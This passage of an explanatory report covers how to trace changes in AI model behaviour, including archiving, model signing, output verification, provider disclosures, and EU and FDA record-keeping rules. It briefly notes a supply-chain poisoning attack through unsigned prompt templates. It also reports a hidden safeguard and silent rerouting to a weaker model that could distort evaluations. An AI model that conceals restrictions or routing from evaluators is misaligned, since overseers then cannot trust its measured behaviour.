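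Customers of a hosted model usually can't archive the system, and resending an old request is a poor substitute. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), none of four repeated calls to a hosted model reproduced the original answer, even with the same text and random seed. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls is a small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed. In a larger test, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests to a hosted model on two days, and 22 rankings differed although every identifier in the responses was the same. Repeats within one day differed about as often, so most of those differences were noise rather than drift.

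Even a complete archive needs suitable hardware, and companies eventually retire their chips. Cankaya's emulator may help because it runs on ordinary processors. It exactly reproduced the activations that four types of Nvidia chip compute for a small Qwen model, but it does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most of the largest models use.

### Storing activations, summaries or the model

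Suppose the engineers keep every activation for a fixed probe set of 1,000 prompts, each 500 tokens long. With 4,096 activations per token and two bytes per value, one layer would take up 1,000 × 500 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 4.1 GB. All 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take up 131 GB per evaluation, or 1.6 TB for a year of monthly evaluations.

The model itself is much smaller. Its eight billion weights fill about 16 GB in the same format, as much as four layers of activations, and the prompts fill about 2 MB. A team that can run the archived model again can recompute any activation, including those from layers nobody measured in January. Cankaya suggests storing the hash of one late result to check that such a replay is exact. The last layer's activations at the end of a long text would work, because they depend on almost all the computation before them. The hash takes up 32 bytes, but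 it can't show how far apart two results are.

If replay is impossible, summaries preserve part of the information.

| What the team keeps for one layer | Size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 4.1 GB | Nothing for that layer |
| 32 numbers per token (random projection) | 32 MB | Accurate scores for new probes |
| Average activation of each prompt | 8.2 MB | Features that are active on single tokens |
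| Average activation of the whole set | 8.2 KB | Differences between prompts |
| Probe score of each prompt | 2 KB | Everything the probe did not measure |

The team can use January's average activation over the whole set to calculate the mean score that any later linear probe would have given then, provided that the average covers the same tokens. This works because the probe's mean score is w · x̄ + b. But the team can't tell from the average whether scores rose on half the prompts and fell on the other half. They also can't tell how often a sparse autoencoder's feature was active, because that depends on whether each activation passes a threshold.

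A *random projection* shortens each activation vector by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix with few rows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check a provider's computations, because distances between the short vectors are roughly proportional to distances between the full ones. Such projections would therefore show the size of a drift well, but they are less suitable for probes. In the earlier example, w has length 0.02, the activations shift by a vector of length 4 and the score rises by 0.020. An estimate of that rise from 32 projected numbers per vector would typically be off by about 0.015. Adding prompts would not reduce the error, because every prompt's activations go through the same matrix.

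### When a company can't keep users' messages

The inputs take up little space, but companies often have to delete them. Support requests contain names, account details and complaints, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it.

Storing hashes or activations instead of requests can still expose what users wrote. Anyone who guesses a short message can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the result with the stored hash. Activations retain much of a request's content, which is why probes work, so a company should protect them as it would the request. Public conversations and prompts written by staff are safer to keep, but they can miss new kinds of use. OpenAI's replay forecasts were also less accurate with old public conversations than with recent private ones. Volunteers could agree to long storage, though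 they may not resemble other users.

The engineers can also make the comparison before deleting the messages. Each month, they run the new requests through both last month's system and the current one. Suppose the live reading was 0.212 in February and 0.231 in March, and February's system gives 0.222 on March's requests. The new requests then added 0.010 and the changes to the system added 0.009. Adding up these monthly amounts shows how much of the rise from January to June came from each source, and the company never keeps a request for longer than a month. Sampling errors from the months in between largely cancel, because each month's sample is added once and subtracted once. But the engineers can't measure the interaction, just as they can't when January's weights are lost.

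### Registries, signatures and bills of materials

Several kinds of tool can produce parts of a manifest automatically. They offer different guarantees.

| Tool | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model registry | A version label refers to one set of files, if nobody can overwrite them | Whether the server loaded those files |
| Hash-linked lineage | Nobody has altered the recorded history unnoticed | Whether the record was correct to begin with |
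| Container image | The same programs and libraries | Driver, chip type, batch size |
| Signed model | The signer approved exactly these files | Unsigned files, and changes made while loading |
| Build provenance | Who built a file, from what and how | What happened after the build |
| Bill of materials | A standard list of models, datasets and software | Whether the list is true and complete |

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, review 44 studies of such tools and related controls. One system combines Git with Data Version Control, which tracks large data files, to record each dataset with its annotations and the model's checkpoints. Another hashes the data, code, settings and weights, then hashes those hashes until a single *root* remains. It stores the root in a public ledger, so a later change to any file would produce a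 root that doesn't match the stored one. Other projects use PROV-O, a web standard for describing how one item was derived from another, which lets an auditor search for every model that used a certain dataset. The review found few long-term tests in real production. It also found that tools rarely connect monitoring signals to these histories, which engineers need to do to trace a drifting reading to a change.

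Model signing is more widely used in practice. In the format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), and IBM publishes instructions for checking its Granite models. Kalu and Davis point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) that a signature still works on mirrors and re-hosted copies, where the original registry's security controls no longer apply.

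A signature helps only if somebody checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that checking at serving time is still manual. Publishers also often sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through prompt templates, which signatures commonly don't cover, and notes that signing and checking the entire release would stop it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines the mismatch that occurs when someone signs one version of a model but the server runs a quantized version.

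*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA, a framework for build provenance, records the builder, instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of all dependencies. These records describe the build but not the running program. Codex deleted environment variables each time it started, so even a complete list of the variables present during the build would not have revealed the fault.

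The main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX (now the international standard ECMA-424) and SPDX. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's history without any cryptographic check. Sharif adds that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

### Checking which model produced an answer

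A manifest helps people who control the server or trust its operator. A customer may want independent evidence of which model the provider used.

The simplest evidence is the configuration code, or *fingerprint*, that OpenAI and some other providers return. When OpenAI introduced its version, its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) said that infrastructure updates might change the code "a few times a year". In 2026, Zhu and Zhang received 19 different codes from OpenAI in one day. Repeated answers agreed 85.4% of the time when the codes matched and 88.4% when they differed, so the code did not predict whether the output would change. DeepSeek's code stayed constant, yet only 87.9% of its repeated rankings matched. Fingerprints are free, but users must trust the provider to report them accurately.

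*Attested hardware* replaces some of that trust with trust in the chip maker. The processor measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A customer can check this signed report before sending any data. The report shows which software started, but it can identify the weights only if that software also checks their hash. *AEX* (2026) notes that attestation is linked to a particular answer only indirectly, unless the application adds a direct link.

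The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the set-up. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3% of throughput on well-configured B200 chips and 30 to 40% with standard serving software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that two models lost 15% and 17% of their normal speed. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Neither study timed the attestation or tested whether an attacker could fake it, so they give no error rate to compare with the other methods.

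Customers who have the weights can *recompute* the answer. Karvonen and colleagues allow for rounding noise while doing so. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each raw score zᵢ and taking the largest total. If the customer knows the random seed, the noise is the same on both sides. Let c be the provider's token and v the one that the customer's copy would choose. The mismatch is

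(z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c),

calculated with the customer's scores. It is zero when the tokens agree, as more than 98% did between honest set-ups. The customer averages it over many tokens and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the range seen on acceptable hardware.

This method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a less precise format for the model's stored context typically took 1,000 to 5,000. If the provider also sends random projections of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights, and the extra data usually amount to a few bytes per token. However, the projections can't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could take any text and run the right model over it. The check takes fairly little compute, since a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. But variation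 between honest servers can hide real changes. For one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, differences between chip types hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

With Cankaya's five facts, the comparison can be exact. An auditor can also check a random sample. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Using integers also allows exact matches, because they give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes such a system, which hashes the model's output on a fixed input.

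None of this works for a customer who lacks the weights and the hidden prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for closed models. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts without revealing them. Later it proves, from random samples of the computation, that an answer is consistent with the identifier. A changed prompt or model would need a new identifier, so customers could detect silent updates. Under the default settings, however, an answer can pass when just under half of its computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so checking every answer from a large commercial model is not yet practical.

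### Three levels of record-keeping

| Level | What the team keeps | What it can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | A manifest for every reading, the fixed probe set, the probe and all individual scores | It can date each recorded change and rule out sources that stayed the same. With an unchanged probe, a rise on the fixed set can't come from users. If several sources changed at once, it can't give their shares. |
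| Better | Also each prompt's average activation, last month's complete system, and raw requests for one month | It can measure the probe's share and divide the rest between requests and system, month by month. |
| Full | Also runnable copies of every version, search indexes, a lasting sample of requests, and several training runs on the same data | It can fill in the whole crossed table, measure interactions, search for the responsible version and test for an unlucky seed. It still can't separate the model's influence on what users write. |

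The full level is practical for a small model that changes rarely. A team that replaced all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model every five hours would have about 725 versions by June, filling 11.6 TB. If each update were instead a 0.1 GB adapter on the same base model, the whole history would take up less than 90 GB.

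## What do providers disclose, and what do regulators require?

A company that rents its model can't fill in most of a manifest itself, because it depends on what the provider publishes about the weights and much of the pipeline. Abraham and Bucknall examined these disclosures for nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven *hosts*, which serve other companies' models.

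### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts. One rater answered them using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. No second rater scored the providers independently, so the level of agreement between raters is unknown.

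The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, ranging from 8 (Meta) to 23 (OpenAI). The individual answers are more useful than the total for judging whether anyone could trace a drift, because about a third of the available points seem to depend on how a provider retires old models.

| What the provider discloses | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
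| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| How to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |

Most changelogs cover launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine changelogs (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave.

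GPT-5 illustrates the last row. OpenAI published a forty-page safety report on "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced its figures. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, though some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest score from several internal versions. Even when a provider names the snapshot, the model name in an API response is only the provider's claim, which a customer could check independently only with methods such as attested hardware.

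A low score means that outsiders can't verify something. It isn't evidence that the provider lacks internal records or has misled anyone.

### One name, ten models

Abraham and Bucknall's main example of a changing alias is "deepseek-chat", which covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives the date of each, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025, so a customer who saw a jump in a monthly evaluation could look for a release at about that time. But V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp came out a week apart, on 22 and 29 September 2025, and a monthly evaluation would have combined their effects.

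By contrast, the host Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so a changed version gets a new identifier, and customers can still call the old ones. An engineer who recorded the hash in January could run the same version again in June, which a crossed replay requires. The engineer would still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other providers could do the same and choose not to. Their conclusion is convincing for weights, which are files that anyone can hash, but less so for a large commercial service, where routers, filters and prompts on many machines may change separately.

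The same model can also have a different pipeline at each host. Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the number format it uses for each model, so a customer who switches hosts may change the model's arithmetic without knowing it.

### Changes since the scorecard

The scorecard's provider documents date from May 2026. DeepSeek has since retired the name "deepseek-chat", but it still changes the models behind existing names. It put a retrained model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" on 31 July, then redirected that name to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on 10 September. On 17 October it updated the model behind the newer name, "deepseek-flash". DeepSeek announced all three changes.

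OpenAI has moved away from dated model names. *GPT-5.5* lists a dated default snapshot, "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", whereas *GPT-6 Astra* lists only "gpt-6-astra". OpenAI also calls this a snapshot, and it may be just as fixed, but customers can no longer tell that from the name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, Astra also doesn't return log probabilities or let customers set the temperature. This rules out the two cheapest outside tests for a changed model: log-probability tracking and the border-input method as published.

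Some of OpenAI's changelog entries are useful for attribution. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that improved serving software had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and that the weights were unchanged. If a customer's fixed prompts gave different readings that week, this entry would point to P and rule out W. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, and a fixed, text-only probe set would probably have missed the change.

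Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change, and that undated names such as "claude-opus-5" are fixed snapshots. The request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens can still change. If customers notice different behaviour from a stable ID, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. A customer who has kept the prompts and the instrument constant can therefore narrow the cause to P, but may not learn which part changed, because Anthropic doesn't promise to announce such updates.

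Outsiders cannot use any of these documents to match an API response to an evaluation, so the most important zero in the scorecard still seems correct.

Published evaluation results can also drift. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that graders and test sets change between reports. A chart of one model's scores from successive reports could therefore reflect changes in both W and E. The card's change log also records new HealthBench figures for Astra, because OpenAI had set up the original test incorrectly.

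Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that five figures in the launch announcement, including the hallucination rate, changed within hours of publication. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the individual run. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a score published without those three details is a poor baseline for measuring drift.

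### Providers' reasons

Providers explain why they change models more than why they leave changes undocumented. OpenAI's API reference, as copied in *Backward compatibility*, treats different behaviour between snapshots as a compatible change because model outputs naturally vary, and recommends that customers pin a version and write their own tests. DeepSeek kept old names working so that customers didn't have to change their code. Anthropic offered aliases for convenience and, according to its *Models overview*, typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of release. These are good reasons to have aliases, but they don't explain why a provider couldn't publish the date of every change to a router or classifier.

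Anthropic planned to hide a restriction on Claude Fable 5 from users. The model, released on 9 June 2026, had safeguards that made it less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. A forum post quotes the original text of the *System Card*, which said that users would not be able to see these safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

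That is a reason to limit the model's help, but because the limit was hidden, a researcher who tested Fable 5 on such tasks could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a weakness in the weights. Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that an Opus model answers those requests instead, and recorded the change in the card.

Outside tests of Fable 5 can still measure a mixture of models. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in every independent test it examined, Fable 5 refused some prompts or the system passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator would have to know to look there. If Anthropic made the classifiers that trigger the switch stricter, Opus would answer more of the prompts, and the average score could fall even if neither model's weights changed.

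Contracts can also discourage outsiders from measuring models. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses against building competing products. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking outright, even though Cohere earned the highest percentage of its applicable points. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally protecting researchers and auditors who test models in good faith.

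### Three disclosure triggers

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a provider would have to report a change.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate changes by more than a threshold, or a dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a threshold | Update the documentation |
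| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, search index, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would help most with attribution, because it would record when the pipeline changed even if nobody measured the effect. But its list of components leaves out serving software, hardware and number formats. The trigger also covers only parts of the system outside the weights, so a provider could fine-tune a model without reporting it if the effect stayed below the other two thresholds.

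Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative. The threshold would have to be larger than the noise, which is difficult for agent benchmarks because single runs of the same agent can differ by up to 6 points. If a provider compared each version only with the one before, small declines could add up without setting off the trigger. Comparing every version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent this.

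Providers might also tune their models to the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the benchmarks or letting outside testers use secret prompts, and acknowledge that neither would fully solve the problem. Rotation has another drawback, because every new test set is a change in E. A secret set kept unchanged for several years would be better for measuring drift, if it stayed secret.

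### The EU's AI Act

Existing laws use vaguer triggers. The AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the record-keeping duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems will have to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record. In *Record keeping*, the appliedAI Institute expects a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to supply the details. Logs currently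 typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*.

If a bank's credit-scoring model drifted, logs of this kind would let an investigator compare old and new applications (D) and find the date of a new model version (W). They might not show that a table had gone stale or that new chips had changed the arithmetic (P). They would not normally cover a probe that the bank's engineers had refitted (E), because the probe is not part of the system that scores applicants. The Act generally requires companies to keep the logs for only six months, and a slow drift can take that long to detect, so the earliest logs may be gone by then.

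Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check that it still complies with the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). Providers could use these data to detect that a model had become less accurate, but they would need the logs to find out why.

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, but the definition is narrow. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, it is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Monthly retraining would not count if the provider had planned it in the original assessment, even if the model's internal readings changed a lot. A change in who applies for loans would not count either, because the system is the same,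 so any loss of accuracy would have to be detected through the monitoring under Article 72.

General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date and retaining earlier versions for ten years. Developers of the most powerful models also report their safety evaluations to the EU's AI Office, and update the report when a change materially weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. Such changes can include new training, new tools and more computing per answer. Abraham and Bucknall object that the EU's rules don't clearly define words like "material". The documentation should help to separate changes in W, but a small edit to a system prompt might never appear in it.

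### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical AI by approving some of them in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners;
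- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the performance the new version must reach and how it will be released;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change may need one.

The plan provides good evidence about W because it connects each new version to its training data and test results. It also covers part of E, because the manufacturer has to define the tests beforehand. It is less informative about D, since a hospital's patients can change without any update to the device. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of medical AI in use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties.

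A plan could also authorise the wrong repair. For example, it could let a manufacturer recalibrate a model for a new disease rate when a new scanner caused the shift, a mistake Roschewitz and colleagues warned against. A safer plan would require the manufacturer to identify the type of shift first.

| Records required by | Inputs (D) | Weights (W) | Pipeline (P) | Instrument (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
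| AI Act, high-risk systems | If the logs keep inputs | If the logs keep model versions | Only some changes | Not normally |
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, for documented versions | Material changes | Partly, through evaluation reports |
| FDA change control plan | Only with added monitoring | Yes, for planned changes | Planned changes | Yes, for the tests in the plan |

At best, an investigator could use these records to date a change and rule out some sources. To work out how much each source contributed to the drift, the investigator would also need runnable copies of the old system, which none of these rules expressly requires companies to keep.
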